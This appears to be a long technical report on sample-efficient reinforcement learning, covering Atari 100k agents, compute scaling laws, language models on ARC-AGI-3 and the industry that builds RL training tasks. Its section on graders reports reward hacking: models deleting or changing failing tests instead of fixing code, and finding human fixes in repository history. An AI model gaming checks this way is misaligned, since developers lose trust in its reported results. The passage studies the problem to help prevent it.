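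- Stored games show how an older, weaker version of the agent played. The older the game, the fewer of its rewards EfficientZero uses, and it runs a new search with the current network to estimate the rest. Without this, the median fell to 0.836.

EfficientZero was the first agent to beat the human reference on the benchmark's mean and median scores, though it beat the human in only 14 of the 26 games.

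Other agents skip the search and train by playing imagined games. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, January 2026) reported the first agent of this kind with an interquartile mean above 1. Having the model also predict which parts of the picture will change, rather than only the next picture, raised the score from 0.913 to 1.004.

### What the extra computation buys

Each agent in the following table learned from two hours of play. The times are for one game and come from Schwarzer and colleagues and from *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), which introduced IRIS, another agent that trains in imagined games. SimPLe was the benchmark's original agent. SPR, like BBF, learns directly from stored steps.

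| Agent | Median score | Training time per game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimPLe | 0.144 | 3 weeks on one P100 |
| SPR | 0.415 | 4.6 hours on one P100 |
| EfficientZero | 1.090 | 7 hours on four RTX 3090s |
| IRIS | 0.289 | 3.5 days on one A100 |
| BBF | 0.917 | 10 hours on half an A100 |

IRIS used about 17 times as many A100-hours as BBF but scored less than a third as much, so the method matters at least as much as the amount of computation. EfficientZero also needed about 512 CPU cores, which the GPU figures don't include.

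Progress on the benchmark has been slow since 2024. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) reported a median of 1.286 and a mean of 2.428, and in mid-2025 *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still listed it as the best agent. In August 2026, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* reported an interquartile mean of 1.070, against 1.045 for BBF. Its median was 1.045, below that of EfficientZero V2. The agent beat the human in 14 of the 26 games, the same number as EfficientZero had five years earlier.

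The newest measurement shows how much computation further gains now require. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five BBF networks together and used the average of their estimates as the learning target, which makes the target less noisy. The interquartile mean rose from 0.84 to 0.96, and GPU time rose 8.11-fold. Much of the extra GPU time arises because each of the five networks needs the estimates of all five, so a round of updates takes 25 evaluations instead of one.

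Feigenbaum and colleagues saved compute by making only two updates per step. The original BBF scored 1.045 with eight updates per step. If the two sets of results are comparable, a developer with two hours of data should raise the number of updates before adding networks.

When a simulator can easily supply new frames, training on more of them works better than heavily reusing a few. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) describes an improved version of Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, that trained on 10 million frames, 25 times the benchmark's limit. Training took 7.5 hours on one RTX 3090, broadly similar to BBF's five A100-hours. The agent's median score was 2.06 over 53 games, more than twice BBF's 0.917. Schwarzer and colleagues found the games outside the benchmark harder on average, so the real advantage is probably larger. Heavy reuse therefore wastes compute unless new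 frames are hard to collect.

### Where reuse breaks down

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* traces one failure to repeated use of the same rewarded step. For example, an agent may press fire and gain a point. The next frame looks almost the same, so when the network raises its estimate for firing in the first frame, it also raises its estimate for firing in the next. The learning target includes that second estimate, so the first rises again. If the loop continues, the estimate approaches r / (1 − γ). With r = 1 and γ = 0.997, that is 333 points, even if firing earned only one. The remedy is to bar the target from choosing the same action again immediately after a reward.

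Reusing experience also makes some of the network's parameters grow much larger than the rest, and the network adapts more slowly as the agent meets new situations. The imbalance grew faster with four updates per step than with one. The August 2026 agent monitors the ratio of each layer's largest parameter to its 99th percentile and resets a layer only when the ratio gets too high, whereas BBF resets on a fixed schedule.

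A larger network can't make up for missing experience either. When Feigenbaum and colleagues widened BBF's network fivefold, to about 210 million parameters, its interquartile mean score fell from 0.84 to 0.72 and GPU time rose 14-fold. They attribute the lower score to overfitting.

Craftax shows a more basic limit. It is a two-dimensional survival game, like a simplified Minecraft, with several levels of dungeons below the starting area. Scores are given as percentages of the maximum. On an easier version, Craftax-classic, *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.4% for an agent that used a learned model and 1 million steps, compared with 65.0% for humans. On the full game, Peng and colleagues' agent reached only 7.23% after the same number of steps, while Zheng and colleagues' reached 54.0% with 135 billion frames. The two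 agents differ in more than experience. Still, an agent that seldom gets past the early part of a game has almost no frames from the later parts to reuse, so a model learned from its frames can't be expected to predict what the dungeons contain.

### Intrinsic performance: a common scale for networks and frames

A developer with a simulator must instead decide how to divide a compute budget between a larger network and more frames of experience. Game scores are an awkward basis for this calculation because a smooth improvement in skill can appear as jumps and plateaus in the score. In Starpilot, for example, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20.

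*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* avoids this by using compute itself as the measure. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute that would train a network of any size, in the same way, to the same score. If the cheapest run that scores 20 took 10^15 FLOPs, every agent that scores 20 has an intrinsic performance of 10^15, whatever its own training used. Hilton, Tang and Schulman found that intrinsic performance I follows a power law in the number of parameters N and the number of frames E:

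I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E).

The other symbols are constants fitted for each game. Each term on the right measures a shortage. With unlimited frames the second term disappears, and network size alone determines the result. With an unlimited network the first term disappears, and frames are the limit. The best network size for a compute budget C then grows as

C^(1 / (1 + α_N / α_E)).

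If the two exponents are equal, the best network size grows as the square root of C, so with ten times the compute, the best network should be about three times larger and train on about three times as many frames. The measured exponent for this growth was between 0.40 and 0.65 for Starpilot and two similar games, and about 0.76 for a one-on-one version of Dota 2. For language models it is about 0.5. Hilton and colleagues suspect that careful measurement might give 0.5 everywhere, but they consider their results inconclusive.

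The same formula predicts how much experience a larger network can replace. For this family of agents on the hard version of Starpilot, even an infinitely wide network, with unlimited compute per frame, would still need about half as many frames as the largest real network to match its final score. It would need 18 million frames to reach a score of about 20, roughly 10,000 times as many as a human, who needs only a few rounds. The comparison is unfair to the agent because people already know how to recognise objects on a screen.

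Agents also need more experience when rewards come longer after the actions that earned them. In a test where the agent labelled handwritten digits, Hilton and colleagues changed the learning rule so that each reward counted towards more of the previous actions. The number of frames needed rose roughly linearly with the number of actions credited. That may be why a network of a given size has to train about 2,000 times longer in Dota 2 than in the digit task to use compute efficiently.

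The best split of compute between a larger network and more frames also depends on how much compute each frame takes. If running the game takes as much compute as running the network, doubling the network's size raises the total by only half. Hilton and colleagues conclude that it is usually wasteful to train a network that takes much less compute to run than its environment.

### Ten times the compute in Craftax

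Intrinsic performance can be used to work out how to divide a budget, but it doesn't predict how good the resulting agent will be. Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead gave single-player agents Elo ratings. Two agents play the same 1,024 generated levels, and the higher score on each level counts as a win. Random play has a rating of 0. The ratings rose steadily with compute, whereas a formula fitted to raw Craftax scores did not match even the runs used to fit it.

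Zheng and colleagues fitted these rules, where M is the best number of FLOPs per frame and C is the total compute:

| Game | Best network size | Elo rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starpilot | M = 5.3 × C^0.44 | 241 × log₁₀ C − 3,186 |
| Craftax | M = 0.53 × C^0.43 | 224 × log₁₀ C − 1,987 |

Under the first rule, a Craftax developer with 10^17 FLOPs should use a network that takes about 11 million FLOPs per frame, which leaves enough compute for about 9 billion frames. With 10^18 FLOPs, the network should use about 29 million FLOPs per frame (2.7 times as many) and see about 34 billion frames (3.7 times as many). Under the second rule, this tenfold increase in compute gives a gain of 224 Elo, which means that the new agent should beat the old one on about 78% of levels. In Starpilot, the same increase in compute should give 80%.

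When Zheng and colleagues tested the rules at 10^18 FLOPs, ten times the largest budget they had fitted, the predicted network size was 3% too large in Craftax and 31% too large in Starpilot. The Starpilot error lowered performance by only 8 Elo, so a developer doesn't need to choose the size precisely.

At 10^19, the shortfall of about 80 Elo left the Craftax agent at 2,186, only 98 points above the best agent at 10^18, whereas the rule predicted a gain of 224. The 10^19 agent would beat the 10^18 agent on about 64% of levels, rather than the predicted 78%. Zheng and colleagues tried only one network size at this budget, so another size might have done better, but the returns may also be starting to shrink.

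The run still set a record of 54.0%, more than double the previous best published score of 20.6%, by an agent trained on 4 billion frames. Zheng and colleagues point out that they aimed to use compute efficiently and did not try to save frames. By the earlier estimate for 10^19 FLOPs, one such run would cost about $110.

Finding the rules took much more compute. At 10^17 FLOPs alone, Zheng and colleagues tried seven learning rates and seven batch sizes on four network sizes, with five runs of each combination. Those 980 runs used about 10^20 FLOPs per game, ten times as much as one final run. The same search at 10^19 FLOPs would have used 100 times as much compute as this one, so the rules save compute only when the final run is large or when developers use them many times.

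### When a smaller network does better

The Craftax trend briefly reverses at low compute budgets. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 FLOPs, lost to it at 3 × 10^14, and beat it again at 10^15.

Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the reversal comes from the game's design. On most levels, the agent must defeat eight enemies to open the door to the next level, but the first door is always open. Fighting is easier than reaching that door, which lies inside a mountain, so the agent learns to fight first. It stops fighting once it learns that entering the dungeon gives more reward. Because the agent replaces one skill with another, it doesn't need a larger network, and the smaller one can train on more frames with the same compute. The success rates for fighting and for entering the dungeon support this explanation.

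A similar switch could happen in any game that rewards an easy skill the agent later has to abandon. Zheng and colleagues therefore warn that some environments may have no such scaling law. They also tested only one learning algorithm, which uses neither stored experience nor a learned model, so the exponents may differ for agents like BBF and EfficientZero.

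## Unfamiliar puzzle games: learning within a single session

Language models now play puzzle games under a much tighter limit than the two hours of play in the Atari 100k benchmark. They have never seen the game, may not train on it, and get a single attempt of a few hundred actions. Their parameters stay fixed throughout, so anything they learn about the game must be in the text they reread before each move.

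### Games without instructions

The main test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 hand-made games that the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released in March 2026. According to the Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the screen is a grid of 64×64 cells in 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts.

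Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. In one game, a key rotates a container and another pours paint, and the player must discover that the aim is to copy a small picture in the corner. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". Each game starts with an easy level that shows the basic interaction, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones.

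The Foundation wrote its own game engine to run at 1,000 frames per second or more, so an agent could in principle practise each game for millions of steps. To prevent this, it published only 25 of the games. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. Guessing does not help much either, because the Foundation required that a million random actions fail to beat any level after the first.

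The Foundation says that humans can solve every game, but this doesn't mean that most people can. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the Foundation kept it if at least two of them finished all its levels.

### The score

The score depends on the number of actions. For each level that an agent finishes,

level score = (h / a)²,

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the agent took. To find h, the Foundation ranks the testers who finished the level by their number of actions and takes the middle one. An unfinished level scores 0. Later levels count for more, with level 1 having weight 1, level 2 weight 2 and so on. Suppose an agent plays a five-level game like this:

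| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not finished | 0% |

The weighted sum is 1 + 0.5 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 5.5 out of a possible 15, so the agent scores 37% on the game. An agent that finished all five levels with twice the human's actions would score 25%. A low score can therefore mean either that an agent got stuck or that it used many more actions than the human.

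An agent that uses fewer actions than the baseline can score up to 1.15 on that level, which can make up for slower levels. (The limit applies after squaring in the Foundation's text but before squaring in its formula.) The score for a game still cannot exceed the weighted share of levels finished. To save money, the Foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so any level an agent finishes earns at least 4%.

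At launch, AI systems were compared with the second-best of the ten testers, and beating that person earned nothing extra, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By April, the Foundation had switched to an easier baseline, the middle finisher, which the scores below use.

### From below 1% to 81% in nine months

These are the best official results over the year, all on the semi-private games and all with the same software around the model:

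| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

In a five-level game, a model that matches the human baseline on the first level and then gets stuck scores 1/15, or 6.7%. If it did this in one game out of 13 and failed completely in the rest, it would score about 0.50% overall.

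ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded runs from the spring for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* to find out what went wrong. Most often, the models noticed what a key did but didn't work out what it was for. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had seen the container rotate by its fourth action and the paint pour by its sixth, but it never combined the two. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 took a game about key combinations for Breakout and wasted its actions on that theory.

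Models sometimes won a level despite misunderstanding the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken idea that a click teleports its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but it kept clicking the targets and never recovered. Agents have so few actions available that one wrong idea can use up most of them.

Claude Opus 5 was the first to do much better. It solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above the human level, and translated some puzzles into algebra, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra went further in the same direction by inventing a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for a planned change to a coloured mechanism, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra could use these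 notes to predict what an action would do before taking it, much as EfficientZero and DreamerV3 use their learned models.

### What the model is allowed to remember

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, the software that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and passes its actions to the game. ARC Prize keeps its standard harness simple so that models from different companies play under the same conditions.

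Current models write out private reasoning before each reply, often at length. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result, it found that the standard harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model receives each screen as text with 4,096 cells, so the harness had room for about 40 screens. By its 100th action, an agent could no longer see its first experiments.

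In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports keeping the reasoning and replacing the deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. The same model scored 7.8% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, so the public games are evidently easier, and the 38.3% does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Opus 5, which scored 30.2%.

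Chollet accepted the point, saying in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that general settings a company offers to all its customers are legitimate if the settings and the cost are reported. He still objects to harnesses built for the benchmark, and the Foundation has good evidence for treating them differently. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with a harness that Duke University researchers had designed around a few public games, and 0% without it. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness contained its designers' strategies, which did not carry over to the other game, whereas a longer memory should be useful in any game.

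ARC Prize now publishes a second score, from a "provider adapter" that preserves the model's reasoning and uses the provider's own compaction. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the newest pairs of scores, which the Foundation released on December 4: 100% and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 97.5% and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The provider adapter seems the fairer comparison with people, because human testers also remember their earlier thinking. But memory explains only part of the year's progress. Even in the standard harness, which doesn't keep a model's earlier reasoning, OpenAI's models went from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. And GPT-5.6 Sol was still far from perfect on the easier public games after OpenAI fixed its memory.

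### More thinking, smaller bill

Developers can set how much a model reasons before it replies, a setting called reasoning effort. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at all six levels and recorded what each run over the semi-private games cost:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
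| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the provider adapter, the total cost fell with each increase in reasoning effort, and the run with the most reasoning cost 26% less than the run with none. With the standard harness, the cost also tended to fall from medium effort upwards. The likely reason is that every action requires another request, in which the model has to process the conversation again. A model that reasons longer wastes fewer actions, so it makes fewer requests. This probably depends on the task, and on a single question with no actions to save, longer reasoning would only add to the cost.

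The low setting in the standard harness is an oddity, since it scored half as much as no reasoning at all.

Remembering also saved money and time. In the cases both harnesses solved, the provider adapter used 49% fewer tokens, and across all runs it was 3.66 times faster.

Scores have risen much faster than costs. GPT-5.5's spring run cost about $10,000 and scored 0.43%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Astra's best run cost less than twice as much and solved almost everything.

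### Thirteen dollars for a human

Astra's run on 55 games cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, or $12.78 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra therefore cost about 27 times as much per attempt, not counting the completion payments.

The Foundation paid testers for failed attempts as well as successful ones, so comparing cost per solved game is more favourable to the model. In the worst case for the humans, only two of ten testers solved a game, and the Foundation paid ten fees and two bonuses, $138 in all, or $69 per solution. Astra still cost five times as much. Another year of falling prices could close that gap.

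The final training run for the Generals.io agent would cost as much as seven or eight of Astra's puzzle games, and the finished agent can then play for almost nothing. Training a specialist agent is far cheaper for a game that someone wants to play thousands of times. A language model makes sense for a game or task that comes up once, if the customer can pay for the inference compute.

Smaller models may bring that price down. ARC Prize also runs a contest for programs that run offline, and the winners must release their code. Tufa Labs won the first mid-year prize with a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python code (ARC Prize, 2026), and Faisal reports that it won the final contest with 72.56%. According to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release from the runner-up, 4,923 teams competed. The contest scores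 are not directly comparable with Astra's, because contestants may build their software specifically for ARC-AGI-3, while companies' general models on the official leaderboard are not supposed to be built for it.

### Fewer actions than people

With the provider adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a model understands a game's mechanics, it generally uses about as few actions as a person. It had expected action efficiency to still separate humans from machines even after models could finish the games.

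The baseline is again the median finisher on each level. The ranking excludes people who gave up, so Astra is beating a group that did better than the average tester. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average tester would score about 48%, counting failures. But half the finishers did at least as well as the baseline by definition, so the 96.0% does not show that Astra is more efficient than the quickest people.

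The measure also excludes thinking, since only moves in the game count as actions and a model can write any amount of reasoning between them. The testers had about 20 minutes per game, and their bonus was for solving it, so they had little reason to study the screen for several minutes to save a click. Astra needs few actions partly because it uses more computation, as BBF does when it reuses every Atari frame. Astra takes this tradeoff much further, needing tens of actions where BBF needs tens of thousands.

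### Had the models practised on similar puzzles?

Because the games are hidden, a model can't memorise their solutions, but a company could still generate thousands of similar games and train its model on them. The Foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, whether deliberately or not. While testing Gemini 3 on these puzzles, it noticed the model using their usual number code for colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

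Opus 5 was developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and Anthropic has not explained the model's jump in score on it. The Decoder considers training on similar puzzles a plausible cause but has no evidence that it happened. Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, provides an indirect check of this explanation. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, a statistical tie with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and its lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

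Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre, though results on Witness cannot show what data Anthropic used. If he is right, part of the gain came from more training tasks rather than from a general ability to learn on the spot. The model he checked scored 30.2%, and finding out how much of the later rise has the same explanation would require a similar private test of GPT-6 Astra.

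### What remains of the argument about unseen games

Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, and colleagues have argued that language models fail at video games they have not seen before. The spring 2026 results fit this claim very well. Every leading model scored below 1%, and ARC Prize's replays show models treating new games as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. The claim no longer holds in general, because in the autumn GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of 55 hidden games and used fewer actions than the typical successful human.

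A narrower version of the claim survives. ARC Prize cautions that the games have deterministic mechanics and fixed goals, and most people finish or abandon one within ten minutes. The games also wait for the player. The commercial games in which OpenAI reports successes for GPT-5.6 Sol mostly do too, and people have written a great deal about all three of them, Pokémon FireRed, Slay the Spire and the opening stages of Baba Is You. The best counterexample is Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. The model beat a randomised daily challenge in it, but the game is a sequel to a game covered in its training data.

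An unfamiliar real-time game would be a much harder test. Astra can reason for minutes before an action only because the game doesn't change while it reasons. In a game like StarCraft II, the opponent would keep building. None of these results shows that a language model can learn such a game in its first session.

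## Software and office work: the supply of training tasks

A language model starts an unfamiliar game with only what it learned in earlier training. For software and office work, companies now do much of that training by reinforcement learning on training tasks. Unlike with Go, a model eventually has little left to learn from each task, so an industry has grown up to supply new ones.

### One task from start to finish

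Suppose an online shop's program charges the wrong total whenever a customer uses a voucher. To make a training task out of this bug, a developer puts five things in a folder, following the format that *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) uses:

- an instruction in ordinary language, such as "Customers with a voucher pay the wrong total. Fix it."
- the files for building a container, which is an isolated copy of a computer system with the shop's code in it
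- a reference solution, to show that the bug can be fixed
- test scripts that run at the end and record the reward
- a configuration file that limits the resources an attempt may use

The instruction also has to give exact file locations and output formats, because a test script that checks only one location will give 0 to a correct result saved elsewhere.

The training program then starts, say, 64 identical containers, and the model works in each one, reading files, running commands and editing code. Its choices are partly random, so the 64 rollouts differ. Each rollout scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. If 16 pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training adjusts the parameters to make the actions in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failures less likely. GRPO, the method the Chinese company DeepSeek used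 for its R1 model, works roughly like this.

Office tasks follow the same steps. The container might hold a copy of a holiday-rental website, the instruction might ask for the cheapest two-bedroom flat on certain dates, and the grader would compare the model's answer with the right one. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the developers of the Chinese model Kimi can run more than 10,000 containers at once.

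### Why the supply runs out

In self-play, an agent always has an opponent of about its own strength, so Go never becomes too easy or too hard for it. But the difficulty of fixing a bug in a voucher program doesn't adjust to the model. If all 64 rollouts fail or all 64 pass, each one's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing.

In January 2026 Barber and Denain published a report for Epoch AI based on responses from 18 people at AI developers and companies that build training tasks. Several wanted the model to pass a new task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a 2% pass rate, a batch of 64 rollouts contains at least one success about 73% of the time. One respondent suggested dropping a task when the pass rate reaches around 70%. A task that the model never solves may become useful after the model has learned from easier ones, but it may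 also be impossible. To check, someone has to try solving it without seeing the answer.

Training tasks have to get harder as models improve. Jerry Wu, the head of Halluminate, which builds simulations of finance work, told Inc. Russia that its environments have to double in difficulty roughly every six to eight months to stay useful for the leading models. Wu has a commercial interest in selling harder environments, but the pass rates also suggest that they are needed.

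Developers can find many tasks on GitHub, the website where programmers share code. A pull request there is a proposed change, often a bug fix with new tests, so it already contains a problem, a solution and a grader. Kourabi and Patel describe how the SWE-rebench project automated the search, starting with 450,000 pull requests from 30,000 code repositories. A language model wrote the installation instructions for each candidate, and the project's software ran the tests before and after the human fix. At least one test had to fail before the fix, all the failing tests had to pass after it, and no other test could break. Only 21,336 candidates, or 4.7%, met these conditions.

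Another project, SWE-smith, adds bugs to working code, for example by having a language model introduce a subtle error or by flipping the two branches of an if-statement. It keeps the bugs that make at least one existing test fail. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. At the prices below, that many custom-made tasks would have cost between $5 million and $49 million.

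Public code is limited, however, and every developer can use it. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired failed startups just for their private code. Office work has no equivalent of GitHub. Companies rarely publish complete records of how they process a claim or close their books, because the records contain private data. Task builders therefore have to invent the files, emails and accounts, and make sure that names, dates and amounts agree across them.

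### Graders that reward the wrong thing

The update reinforces whatever scored well, including reward hacking, where the model scores well without doing what the developer wanted. Suppose the voucher task leaves its test files where the model can edit them. In 64 rollouts, four fix the bug and 12 delete the failing test. All 16 score 1 and get the same +0.75, so three quarters of the positive reinforcement goes to deleting tests. In the next round more rollouts will delete the test, and after a few rounds the model may hardly ever fix the bug.

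*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) reports that an outside evaluator found Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, changing tests so that they passed instead of fixing the code. Anthropic greatly reduced the problem in Claude 4 by improving its training environments, clarifying the rewards and monitoring the model's behaviour. Models have also found subtler shortcuts. If the developer forgets to remove the later history from a code repository, the model can look up the change in which a human fixed the bug.

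*UI-Mate* (2026), a project on agents that operate a computer through its screen, sets a minimum standard for graders:

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1,

where R is the grader, E₀ is the state of the computer at the start and E* is the state after a correct solution. This catches graders that are plainly broken, but many bad ones satisfy it. If the instruction is to email a report to Ana, a grader that only checks whether the "sent" folder contains a message gives 0 at the start and 1 after the correct solution. It also gives 1 for a blank email to Bob. UI-Mate therefore has a separate stage that stress-tests each grader against the instruction and repairs it.

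Graders can also be too strict and fail a correct answer because of harmless formatting. The XLANG Lab, which built the computer-use test *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), checked for both loopholes and excessive strictness. One possible loophole was in a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where a grader that checks only the stops would give full marks to a driving route.

Some work, such as making a good slide deck, has no test that a program can run. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* (2026) describes how suppliers hire management consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of points to check, for such work. Another language model often marks the work against the rubric. The model in training can then learn to get high marks without doing the work well, which is called reward hacking. For this reason, XLANG Lab used language models for only 11.5% of the total score in OSWorld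 2.0, and gave them yes-or-no checklists. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in a task, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve.

### What companies pay

Barber and Denain collected these prices, except for the simple website copy, which comes from Kourabi and Patel:

| Item | Price |
| --- | --- |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
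| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with one supplier | often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the ordinary price |

A copy of a website or program can be used for hundreds of tasks. If the $300,000 copy of the office chat program Slack were used for 300 tasks, it would add $1,000 to the cost of each, and the simple website copy would add about $67. Coding environments can often be used for only one task, but they are cheap to set up. OpenAI has bought hundreds of the simple website copies, according to Kourabi and Patel, which means it has spent at least several million dollars on them. It can reuse them for later models.

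The interviewees complained more about quality than price. A researcher at an AI developer said that many website copies were buggy, hastily made with AI, and useless for training. One founder said it was hard to manage experts and check their work, but not especially hard to find them. Companies also struggle to tell whether their contractors are having a language model write the tasks. Another founder's revenue was limited only by how fast the company could make good enough tasks.

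Suppliers have grown quickly since then. Mercor, one of the largest, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and cited by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*. About 91% came from AI model developers. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, reports that Mercor bought Deeptune, a builder of simulated workplaces, in July and said its own revenue had reached a rate of $2 billion a year. Revenue at its competitor Snorkel AI rose from about $20 million a year to more than $350 million in twelve months, according to Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. These totals include other kinds of training data, so they reflect developers' spending on human expertise in general and are of little use for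 estimating the price of a task.

Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Expert labour doesn't get cheaper with each generation of chips, so the cost of hand-made tasks should fall much more slowly than the cost of compute.

Suppliers can recover some of the cost by selling the same task again. ChinaTalk estimates American suppliers' sales to Chinese AI developers at roughly half a billion dollars, partly for environments that American developers have already bought. Later buyers pay less and avoid wasting compute on bad tasks. American developers can prevent resale by buying exclusive rights, which cost four to five times the ordinary price, as Barber and Denain also found.

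Even so, tasks take a small part of developers' budgets. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025, while OpenAI was projected to spend around $19 billion on research compute in 2026. Developers could afford to buy more tasks, so if tasks limit progress, as Barber and Denain believe, the shortage is of people who can make and check good ones.

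### Does a cheap task waste compute?

Mechanize, a company that sells software tasks to AI developers, has argued that its customers should pay much more per task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) calculate what it costs to train on one:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per task per run.

A developer uses a task in experiments and in the final training of several models. Five uses bring the compute cost to $2,400 per task. One argument is that spending that much on compute for a $100 task makes little sense, because data and compute work together, and saving on one wastes much of the other.

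Erdil and colleagues use $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged customers for text from its Grok 4 model, because xAI could have sold the same compute at that price. The 64 attempts follow DeepSeek's R1. The 500,000 tokens are a forecast, based on a typical attempt at a difficult task taking about 100,000 tokens in August 2025 and a trend of fivefold growth per year. At 100,000 tokens, the cost is $96 per run and $480 for five runs, which matches their advice at the time to spend about $500 per task. They expected that amount to rise to a few thousand dollars within a year.

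The calculation is a good argument against very cheap tasks. A $100 task with $2,400 of compute costs $2,500 in total. Spending $600 on the task instead raises the total by 20%, so it is worthwhile if the model learns over 20% more from the better task. But the calculation doesn't show that developers should spend as much on tasks as on compute. That depends on how much better a $2,400 task is than a $600 one, which Erdil and colleagues don't measure. The $15 price also includes xAI's profit margin, so a developer's own costs are lower.

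Ryan Greenblatt, writing in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), thought it reasonable to spend within the same order of magnitude on a task as on the compute to train on it, but he estimated far less compute. A reader replied below Redwood Research's post that developers probably make about 10,000 attempts, which would multiply his figure by 10 to 100. The estimates compare as follows, with the reader's total worked out from Greenblatt's cost per attempt:

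| Estimate | Cost per attempt | Attempts per task | Compute per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanize, attempts of 100,000 tokens | $1.50 | 320 | $480 |
| Mechanize, attempts of 500,000 tokens | $7.50 | 320 | $2,400 |
| Greenblatt | $0.10 to $1 | 100 to 1,000 | $10 to $1,000 |
| Greenblatt's reader | $0.10 to $1 | about 10,000 | $1,000 to $10,000 |

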